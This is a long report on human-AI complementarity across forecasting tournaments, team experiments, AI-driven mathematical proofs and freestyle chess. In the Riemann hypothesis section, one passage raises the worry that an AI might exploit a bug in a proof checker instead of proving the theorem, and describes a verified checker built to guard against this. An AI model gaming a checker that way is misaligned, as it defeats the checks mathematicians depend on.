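Since then, AI has caught up. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In April 2026, superforecasters were still more accurate than the best AI on the market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 compared with 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and Cassi's ranked above superforecasters on market questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters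 on ForecastBench*.

The human scores date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters each forecast once. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of later questions but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that continuously improving AI is being compared with a two-year-old set of human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

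### Copying the market

ForecastBench also shows entrants a recent market price or crowd forecast for each market question, so an AI can score well by repeating people's forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score an AI would get by only copying. The scores below are for market questions as of August 11, 2026, and use ForecastBench's index, on which 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 50.

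| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, who also saw the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price made the benchmark's own models much more accurate, but they would have done even better by submitting that price unchanged. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were reliably less accurate than the market, and none was reliably more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the market when tested individually. This is better evidence than if Dominus had picked them from the full list, because others had singled them out beforehand.

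Some entries' forecasts closely match the market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and one anonymous entry came within half a percentage point of the price 67% of the time. This does not prove copying, because a good forecaster will often agree with a good market. But an AI that starts from a market price is using the judgment of everyone who traded, so its score is closer to that of a human-AI combination than an AI working alone.

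### Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus reduces this problem by hiding its professional forecasters' answers from the bots. Each season, it compares a team of about ten professionals, called Pros, with a team of the best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports the bot team's average score per question relative to the Pros. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

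| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus reports that the spring comparison used 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. In summer the gap was so small that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still did well in summer, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, compared with nine of the top ten in spring.

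Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that they held five of the top ten places in August 2026. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build such bots, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

The best AI systems are therefore about as accurate as expert forecasters on standard questions. But human forecasters, including Pros, also use language models, according to Metaculus's review. To the extent that they do, the tournament compares human-AI teams with AI alone, and the teams no longer have a clear advantage.

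### Whether human forecasts still improve the best AI

The best evidence that human forecasts still help comes from *AIA Forecaster* (2025). Its AI system was less accurate than the prediction market, but combining their forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. This shows that a strong AI can improve a human crowd's forecasts, but the crowd may have less to contribute to newer systems. Metaculus's review suggests that its crowd forecast now gives the best bots little useful information.

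*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no benefit from combining human and AI forecasts in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures. Combining the best human expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was no better than using the model alone, and no other pairing of a person and a model outperformed both of its members. The researchers combined forecasts made separately, so letting the people and models discuss them might have produced a different result.

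The near-tie on Metaculus is a more promising case for averaging, because under the Brier score the average of two equally accurate forecasts beats both whenever they differ. In spring 2026, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, while the bots tended to win by larger margins, so the two teams' forecasts did differ. But Metaculus scored the teams separately in that analysis and did not report how an average of the two would have done.

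The gain could be very small if people and AI make nearly the same errors, as they did on a set of questions that Byun and Wilder studied, though that set may be unusual. Adding weak forecasters can also make a team less accurate. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far below the ten best bots. An organisation with a strong AI would do better to add a few accurate people who often disagree with it than a large crowd of average forecasters.

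### What people contribute

People can contribute by deciding what to ask, before anyone gives a probability. The petrol question had to specify a market, a product, a month and a source for the price. Software can write such questions from data series, as it does for half of ForecastBench, while Metaculus's staff write theirs by hand. A very accurate forecast is of little use if it is irrelevant to the decision, but accuracy scores don't measure how well a question was chosen or written, because everyone answers the same one.

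Many decisions depend on conditional questions, such as how a new policy would change the crime rate. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, the researchers Alexander consulted thought that AI was still worse than the top superforecasters at conditional questions.

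People can also find information, but AI now does much of this itself. In a live test described in Metaculus's review, removing AIA Forecaster's access to search made its Brier score (lower is better) 3.6 times as high. Tournament questions mostly concern public events, so they give people few chances to use private information, such as something a supplier told them by phone.

The last step, adjusting the probability, often needs no person. Software can correct a system that is habitually too confident or too cautious with a formula fitted to past forecasts:

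adjusted log-odds = a + b × original log-odds.

If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a forecast of 80% becomes 67%. Metaculus found that this type of correction improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. A person who changes the number further needs a reason specific to the question, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example.

Combining human and AI forecasts, whether by formula or by simple averaging, helps little when both make the same new mistake. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have both repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would by the end of the year solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and AI solved one that autumn.

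## AI in groups of people

People in a forecasting crowd may never meet, but the members of most work groups talk to each other and divide up a task. AI can replace a member, join as an extra one, or advise each person separately.

Most experiments on groups do not test for complementarity, because they compare people working with AI to people working with a human colleague and do not test AI alone. The comparison shows whether AI is a good substitute for a colleague, which matters to employers, but AI alone might outperform both groups.

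### An innovation workshop at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports a field experiment with 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. In one-day online workshops in 2024, they developed ideas for products, packaging or marketing that their own business units needed. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then scored the 550 proposals without knowing how each was produced.

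| Condition | Proposals | Quality (standard deviations above a person alone) | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, so two employees working separately with AI could produce two proposals of that quality, while a pair would produce one. Adding a colleague to a person with AI hardly changed the average quality, but pairs with AI wrote the largest share of top-rated proposals, which Procter & Gamble cared about most. The pairs' lead in top-rated proposals over people working alone without AI is statistically significant, but their leads over the other two groups could be due to chance.

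AI also supplied some of the expertise that people usually get from colleagues. R&D staff working alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas, and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared with AI. Among staff who rarely worked on new products, pairs without AI scored only slightly higher than individuals without AI (+0.02, an imprecise estimate), while individuals with AI scored 0.32 higher.

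People were worse at choosing among their ideas when they had AI. Each person or pair wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, and those with AI about 37% of the time. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. The ideas people chose with AI were still better, because their ideas were better on average. Companies might do best to generate ideas with AI and let people choose among them, but the experiment did not test that.

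The experiment had no AI-alone condition, so it cannot show complementarity. This gap is serious because the AI wrote more than three-quarters of the sentences in many of the final proposals, and GPT-4 might have scored just as well on its own.

Proposals from individuals with AI were also more than twice as long, at about 890 words compared with 380. Among people without AI, longer proposals did not score higher, so the raters probably did not just reward length. But those proposals were mostly short, so they are weak evidence of how raters judge much longer ones.

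### A person or an AI agent as a partner

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, compared human and AI partners. They gave 2,234 people 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each person worked either with another person or with an agent based on GPT-4o, which could send messages, edit text, and choose or generate images. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had, but about 95% of those with an AI partner recognised that it was an AI.

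Pairs of people submitted an average of 7.6 ads, or 3.8 per person. People paired with an AI agent submitted 5.8 each, which is about 50% more per person but 24% fewer per team. The agent replaced part of what a second person contributed. How much is unclear because nobody worked alone. If a person alone would have made five ads, the agent added almost one, but if they would have made six, it slowed them down.

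People paired with an AI sent 56% more messages than people paired with another person and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, because they gave the AI instructions instead. One, for example, asked for an image of a professional-looking person at a desk. People in human pairs apologised for fetching coffee and discussed whether blue or green would look better. Human pairs who spent more of their messages on social talk submitted more ads, whereas people with an AI who kept to the task made better ads. These are correlations, and people used to working with AI may both write more direct messages and make better ads.

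Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale, but their images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. They found no overall difference in clicks, cost per click or time spent reading the report. Each extra point of text quality was associated with about 3.5% more clicks, so the human-AI teams' better text would be expected to bring only about 1% more clicks. The experiment was too small to detect such a difference reliably. The results are compatible with human-AI ads getting between about 6% fewer and 4% more clicks.

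### Replacing a familiar teammate

An AI that is better than a person at a task can still make a team worse. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) tested this with a Nintendo game in which teams have one minute to collect ingredients for a recipe. Kogut described the experiment to Harvard Business Review (2024). The game's built-in AI player collected 7.5 ingredients per round when playing alone, compared with 6.4 for the average person.

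In the experiment, 110 two-person teams played 12 rounds. After six rounds, the AI player replaced one member of some teams. In the next round, these teams collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The gap halved over the following four rounds and disappeared in the final round.

Teams shared the screen with another team, so players had to avoid bumping into one another. Columbia Business School, where Kogut works, reports that people became worse at anticipating others' movements and collided more often after the AI was introduced. They also trusted the AI less than their human partners, and 84% preferred to play with a person. The most skilled players adapted better, and their teams collected slightly more ingredients with the AI than before.

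Kogut argues that a change of partner alone does not explain the disruption, because the AI player also disrupted the neighbouring team, even when that team still had both its original members. A new human player did not have this effect. Since the gap had closed by the end, the experiment is better evidence that teams need time to adjust to an AI than that they do permanently worse with one.

Warwick Business School's *AI-Team* presents the Procter & Gamble results as a challenge to the view that AI harms teams by eroding trust and coordination. But the two experiments tested different situations, and AI could easily help in one and do harm in the other. At Procter & Gamble, people gained an assistant without losing a familiar colleague, and they could tell it what they wanted. In the game, an AI replaced a partner in a task that depended on partners predicting one another's movements.

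### Human pairs and human-AI pairs

McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Q&A* that researchers at Penn State compared 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs made up of one person and GPT-4o. The pairs took turns thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick or a fork, and writing short stories. Human-AI pairs thought of about 12 uses per object and human pairs about 10.

The human-AI pairs' ideas also scored higher for originality, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for length. The AI's ideas were about 13 words long, while people's were about three. The adjustment makes sense if extra words raise the score without improving the idea, but it could hide a real advantage if the AI used those words to develop its ideas.

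*Creative or Uncreative Partner*, a preprint, reports that human pairs produced more varied ideas than human-AI pairs, and that this difference grew as the pairs worked. The AI's contributions cannot fully explain the difference, because people's own ideas were also less varied when their partner was an AI. Their responses were less creative too. The researchers suggest that people may have been less engaged with an AI partner, but they did not establish the cause.

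Instructions may help human-AI pairs become more creative. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, pairs in one study became more creative over several rounds only when they received guidance on how to develop ideas together.

Human pairs may not be more creative than AI alone, even if they are more creative than human-AI pairs. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4 with 102 pairs of people on three problems, including how society could save water. Trained judges rated GPT-4's ideas as more creative than the pairs' ideas on two of the problems and about equal on the third. When one copy of GPT-4 criticised another's ideas until it gave them full marks, the resulting ideas were rated more creative than the pairs' on all three. The study did not test human-AI pairs. It also scored each idea separately, so it does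 not show whether GPT-4 kept proposing similar ones.

### Better individuals and a less varied group

AI can improve each person's work while making a group's work more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI-assisted stories were individually more creative but more similar to one another. It also cites Moon and colleagues, who found that essays by people added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4.

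In both of the large workplace experiments, people's work was more alike when they worked with AI. Ads from Ju and Aral's human-AI teams were more similar than those from human pairs, especially when people left more of the writing to the AI. At Procter & Gamble, the gap in quality between each participant's best and worst ideas was as wide with AI as without it, but AI-assisted proposals were closer in meaning. A company could therefore see the usual range of scores even if several proposals were versions of the same idea.

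Similarity between ideas matters most when a company needs only one excellent idea. Suppose ten employees each suggest a product, and each suggestion has a 10% chance of being excellent. If the suggestions are independent, the chance that at least one is excellent is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Now suppose AI raises each idea's chance to 15%, but the ten employees produce only five distinct ideas. The chance of getting at least one excellent idea falls to 56%. They would need at least seven distinct ideas to do better than without AI.

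The pooled studies of creative work suggest that the usual loss of diversity is small, so a large enough improvement in each idea could outweigh it.

### When a crowd makes the same mistakes

Averaging many people's estimates works because, as *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* explains, their partly independent errors cancel out. If N people have the same typical error, s, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, then

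typical error of the average = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

This assumes that people are as likely to guess too high as too low. The table applies the formula to 100 people who estimate the price of a house, with errors in thousands of dollars.

| Crowd | Typical error of one person | Error correlation | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, independent errors | 20 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Without AI, partly shared errors | 20 | 0.3 | 11.1 |
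| All using the same AI | 15 | 0.5 | 10.7 |

With AI, each person's typical error falls by a quarter, from 20 to 15. But if people's errors were independent before and AI gives them a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the crowd's average becomes more than five times as large. Recruiting more people would hardly help, because the error of the average could never fall below 15 × √0.5, or about 10.6.

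However, if people already make many of the same mistakes, for example because they read the same news, their average is off by 11.1 without AI, so using the same AI makes the crowd slightly more accurate. Whether shared advice harms a crowd therefore depends on how independent its members were beforehand.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) argues that if everyone consults one of a few AI models, a crowd of many independent minds shrinks to roughly three to five correlated ones. Using different models might not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Shared errors probably don't fully explain the vote's lower accuracy, because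 it also gave weaker models the same weight as the best one.

AI advice can make people's errors more alike without making a crowd less accurate overall. In Shi and colleagues' study, committees that had seen the AI's answers made more of the same mistakes as the AI, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, seeing model forecasts did not detectably reduce the crowd's accuracy.

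Discussion can improve a group's judgment if its members differ. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had groups of language models discuss tasks such as reviewing research papers and forecasting sports results. Discussion helped groups of different models but not groups of copies of one model. The groups contained no people, but the result is a reason to be cautious about giving every member of a committee the same AI assistant.

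Developers are trying to make AI advice more varied. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes giving the AI different personas, and *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) proposes showing users how close an idea is to the AI's typical answers. Ju and Aral suggest the simpler remedy of having people brainstorm before they use AI.

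## Mathematicians and scientists working with AI

In most of the group experiments, people had to rate the quality of each idea, but a computer can often check whether a mathematical proof is valid. This makes it easier to see what people and AI each add to a mathematical discovery. Mathematical work has roughly five steps: choosing a problem, proposing ideas, carrying them out, checking the result and explaining it.

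### When a program can check the answer

A person who takes an AI's advice usually has to judge whether the advice is right. In some fields, a program can do this instead. A scoring program measures how good a proposed solution is, such as how many discs it fits into a box without overlapping. A proof assistant checks a proof written in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Most of the recent work with proof assistants uses Lean, which has a shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

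With a reliable checker, even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being right, then

P(at least one right answer in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

An AI that writes a valid proof 1% of the time has a 95% chance of producing at least one in 300 independent attempts. Without a program to check them, someone would have to read all 300 to find the three or so that work. A real model gains less from repetition because its attempts tend to fail in similar ways.

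A proof checker does not verify that a formal statement matches the question people meant to ask. Suppose someone means to ask about all positive whole numbers but writes a formal statement that includes zero. An AI might disprove the statement using zero, and the checker would accept the disproof, which is valid but useless. People can spend less time looking for mistakes in proofs, but they have to be more careful when writing the formal statements.

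### A search system, step by step

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for mathematical objects that a program can score. A small example is to place five points in a square with sides of length 1, as far apart as possible:

1. People write a scoring program and a simple starting program. The score here is the smallest distance between any two points, and an arrangement fails if a point lies outside the square.
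2. A language model receives some earlier programs with their scores, and writes a modified program.
3. The system runs the new program and scores the result. Five points spaced evenly around the largest circle that fits in the square score 0.59.
4. Programs with good scores join a collection from which the system picks examples for later rounds.
5. The cycle repeats. A later program might put four points in the corners and one in the centre, which scores 0.71.

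The program that AlphaEvolve improves is often itself a search method. One version may look for rough arrangements, and another may refine them.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it could cover many areas, since setting up a problem took a few hours at most.

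The results still depended on people, who picked problems whose solutions a program could score, wrote the scoring programs and decided what to put in the prompts. Encouragement such as "You can do this" seemed to help, though Gómez-Serrano did not know why. The study reports failures as well as successes, so it gives a fair idea of how often the method worked on the problems the researchers chose.

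AlphaEvolve works only on problems that have a good numerical measure of success, but newer systems write whole proofs. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes one of them, DeepMind's Aletheia, which produced several papers with little human intervention.

### Who did what in 2026

AI's part in mathematics grew quickly in 2026. The table divides the work in the AlphaEvolve study and three later cases.

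| Case | Choosing the problem | Proposing ideas | Carrying them out | Checking | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve study, 2025 | People | AI, with prompts from people | AI | Scoring programs | People |
| Unit distance problem, May 2026 | Erdős, in 1946 | AI | AI | People | People |
| OpenAI's release, October 2026 | OpenAI | AI | AI | Lean for some results | Mostly still to do |
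| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Mostly Claude | Lean and other proof checkers | Mostly still to do |

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many open problems, which became a popular test for AI. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten of them. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main archive of these problems, pointed out that the model had only found already published solutions. Finding forgotten solutions is useful, but the model did not come up with the ideas in them.

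In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than Erdős had thought possible. Nine mathematicians, including Bloom, checked the result.

That month, Tsoukalas and colleagues also reported on an agent that proposes proof strategies and checks each step in Lean. It solved nine open Erdős problems, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). Some open problems have been little studied, and solving nine of those could be weaker evidence of ability than solving one famous problem.

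### OpenAI's hundreds of results

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published around the start of August 2026, is unusually clear about who did what. The model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. The tokens (units of text a model processes) used to find the ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, but as Willison (2026) pointed out, OpenAI did not say how many attempts failed.

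The October release was much larger and did include such a figure. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group counts as one solved problem, the success rate was about 9%. The true rate could be higher, since a group may answer several problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

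*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report, which said that most of the results came from a single prompt. For those results, people chose and stated the problem but contributed little to the solution, so this is close to a test of AI alone.

Checking took more human work. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI said Lean proofs covered the main results of 300 manuscripts, about 42% of the total. By October 8, two days after the release, more than a dozen manuscripts had been revised, and three papers had been withdrawn because of a sign error. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

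### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that the zeros of a certain function (the inputs at which its value is zero) all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros determine how closely the count of prime numbers follows a simple formula.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on the related question of what proportion of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros satisfy the hypothesis. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% do, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. It went through 650 failed ideas, and people mostly offered encouragement, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

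On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a much simpler problem, and he guided Claude to the right setting for combining them in this proof. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. One of its suggestions, how many times to repeat a certain transformation, was so surprising that he expected other mathematicians to "fall out of their chairs".

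Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians in the AlphaEvolve study, told IEEE Spectrum in June, in a passage Willison quotes, that he expected people to do the creative parts and AI most of the technical work. In Alpöge's account, by contrast, Claude supplied some of the main ideas as well as the technical work, though Alpöge chose the direction.

Alpöge released no ordinary paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres reports, so he published 17 million lines of Lean code. By the next day, volunteers had verified the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

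1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in number theory and Lean had already vetted this statement for Mathlib.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

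The final check on a proof matters more when an AI writes it. Breitner, who developed one of the proof checkers, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI had become very good at finding bugs in them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had never seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to, but he still built a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

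### Whether Alpöge was necessary

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge guided it over several months. Claude's failed attempt in August, when it had little guidance, gives this some support. But the two attempts differed in other ways. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result OpenAI announced on October 6, which Claude could not have used in August, and the later attempt may have used a better version of Claude. A better test would give the same model the same starting material without Alpöge's guidance.

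There is more evidence about people working alone. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. It was unfinished, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to Torres. Alpöge and Claude therefore did something no person is known to have done alone. Complementarity also requires that they did better than Claude would have done alone, which is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

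### Explaining a proof that nobody has read

A proof can establish that a theorem is true without giving anyone a useful understanding of why. Days after the Lean check, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes this remark and Tao's proposal that mathematicians should place more value on "proof digestion" and less on being first to prove something. Digestion includes refereeing a proof, explaining it and finding the right version of it, which may not be the first.

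In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that recent AI proofs fail this test. Their argument concerns the purpose of mathematics and does not cast doubt on the truth of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can already use the theorem in their work, but they cannot yet apply the methods behind it to other problems.

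People can explain an AI's proof quickly when it is more manageable. An AI also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker claim that part of the region where the zeros might lie contains none. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through that proof by October 19, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

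Explaining is therefore an important human contribution for now, but people may not remain the only ones who can do it. Alpöge expects the Riemann proof to become much simpler soon, and an AI that can find a proof may also be able to simplify and explain it.

### Hypotheses and experiments

In laboratory science, checking is slow and expensive, so researchers can test only a few of an AI's ideas. For example, in *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025), Guan and colleagues asked Google's AI co-scientist for ways to treat liver scarring. The system, in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, suggested three types of drug, and the geneticist Gary Peltz added two choices of his own. In tests on lab-grown liver tissue, two of the AI's three suggestions reduced scarring, and neither of Peltz's did.

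With only five candidates, this could easily be luck. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at a biotechnology company, objected in New Scientist that researchers already knew the AI's suggestions could reduce scarring. If so, the AI was partly searching the literature, as with the ten Erdős problems in 2025. People chose the disease, decided which suggestions to test and did the experiments.

There is more systematic evidence about choosing experiments in AI research, where an experiment is a computer run. In "TasteVal", Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task from a pool of 24 experts. This is a demanding comparison, because the best of several attempts is likely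 to be much better than a typical expert's.

Jaffe and Sherburn also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a 2.3-fold lead takes less than four months to build, so AI may have only matched the best experts' attempts as recently as the summer. The result is strong evidence that AI can choose experiments well once it has a task. It does not show whether an expert working with Opus 5.5 would do better than the model alone, or whether AI is as good at deciding which questions are worth studying.

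### Why case histories rarely show complementarity

The history of a discovery usually describes one attempt by a person and an AI working together, with no attempts by either alone to compare it with. Once a proof is public, nobody can run a fair comparison on that problem, because people have read the answer and later models may have learned it in training.

Most accounts also leave out failures. If a mathematician and an AI solve three problems together, readers can't judge the result without knowing whether they tried four or 400. OpenAI avoided this problem in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) by publishing its model's attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge that experts had set in advance. But it noted that without expert review, it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct.

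It can be hard to establish which ideas came from whom. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had solved a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, were working on a rival proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof, and OpenAI's denial of all the allegations. Buckmaster credited two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, with the ideas that made his approach possible, and said that he and Alpöge had used several language models to develop those ideas.

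A better study would randomly assign open problems to experts alone, AI alone or experts with AI, with equal time and a limit on computing costs. Lean could check the answers, and the researchers would report every failure. The October release suggests this is now practical, because AI alone solves enough open problems to give a meaningful baseline. The study would also show whether experts should guide the AI throughout, or only on problems it fails to solve from a single prompt.

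### How young mathematicians see their prospects

People starting a career in mathematics have to guess what they will contribute alongside AI. "Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math" (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

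The survey measures what people expect, not how many jobs will disappear, and those most worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. But almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on October 6, and the survey came out before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they might be more pessimistic now.

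## Whether the human contribution lasts as AI improves

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and it became unclear what a person could still add to a chess machine. Young mathematicians now worry about the same question in their own field.

A year later, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, in which each could consult a chess program. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, as he recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). The programs seem to have cancelled much of his advantage in calculation. But the match could not test complementarity, because no computer played alone.

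### The amateurs who won in 2005

Later events, called freestyle chess, allowed any kind of help, including several computers and advice from grandmasters. Players call a chess program an engine and a person working with one a centaur. Researchers later used the word "centaur" for some of the consultants who worked with GPT-4.

In June 2005, two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a large freestyle chess tournament under the name ZackS. Their ratings were 1685 and just under 1400, while grandmasters usually have about 2500. Kasparov concluded that a weak player who uses computers well can beat a strong player who uses them less well. Nielsen (2025), in *When Humans Add Negative Value*, draws nearly the opposite lesson, writing that the pair always played the engine's move and that this is now the best approach to chess.

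The winners' own account, in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), contradicts Nielsen's version. They ran several engines on three computers, picked a few candidate moves from experience or from the engines' suggestions, and divided the analysis between them. In the decisive game, they chose an opening Stephen had tested in hundreds of games and they thought their opponent had not prepared for. On move 23 they rejected the move almost every engine preferred, because another would force the opponent's queen onto a worse square. They won, but that doesn't prove their move was better than the engines' choice.

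Cramton and Stephen were amateur chess players but experienced at computer chess. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the tournament's server, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Chess skill was useful too, since the other three semi-finalists were grandmasters with computers, as ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* reports.

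Luck also played a part. Three of the four games in the final were draws, so the title depended on one win. Two years later, ZackS finished 54th of 112 in a similar tournament and ranked 33rd of 118 on the freestyle rating list. That record is respectable, but it does not suggest that the team's method reliably beat grandmasters, unless rivals had copied it by then.

The tournament is also weak evidence that people improved on the engines. Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, scored 3.5 out of 8 when it played alone in the main stage, and a larger version with human help scored 4. ZackS scored 6.5, but nobody entered the same engines and computers without the two amateurs.

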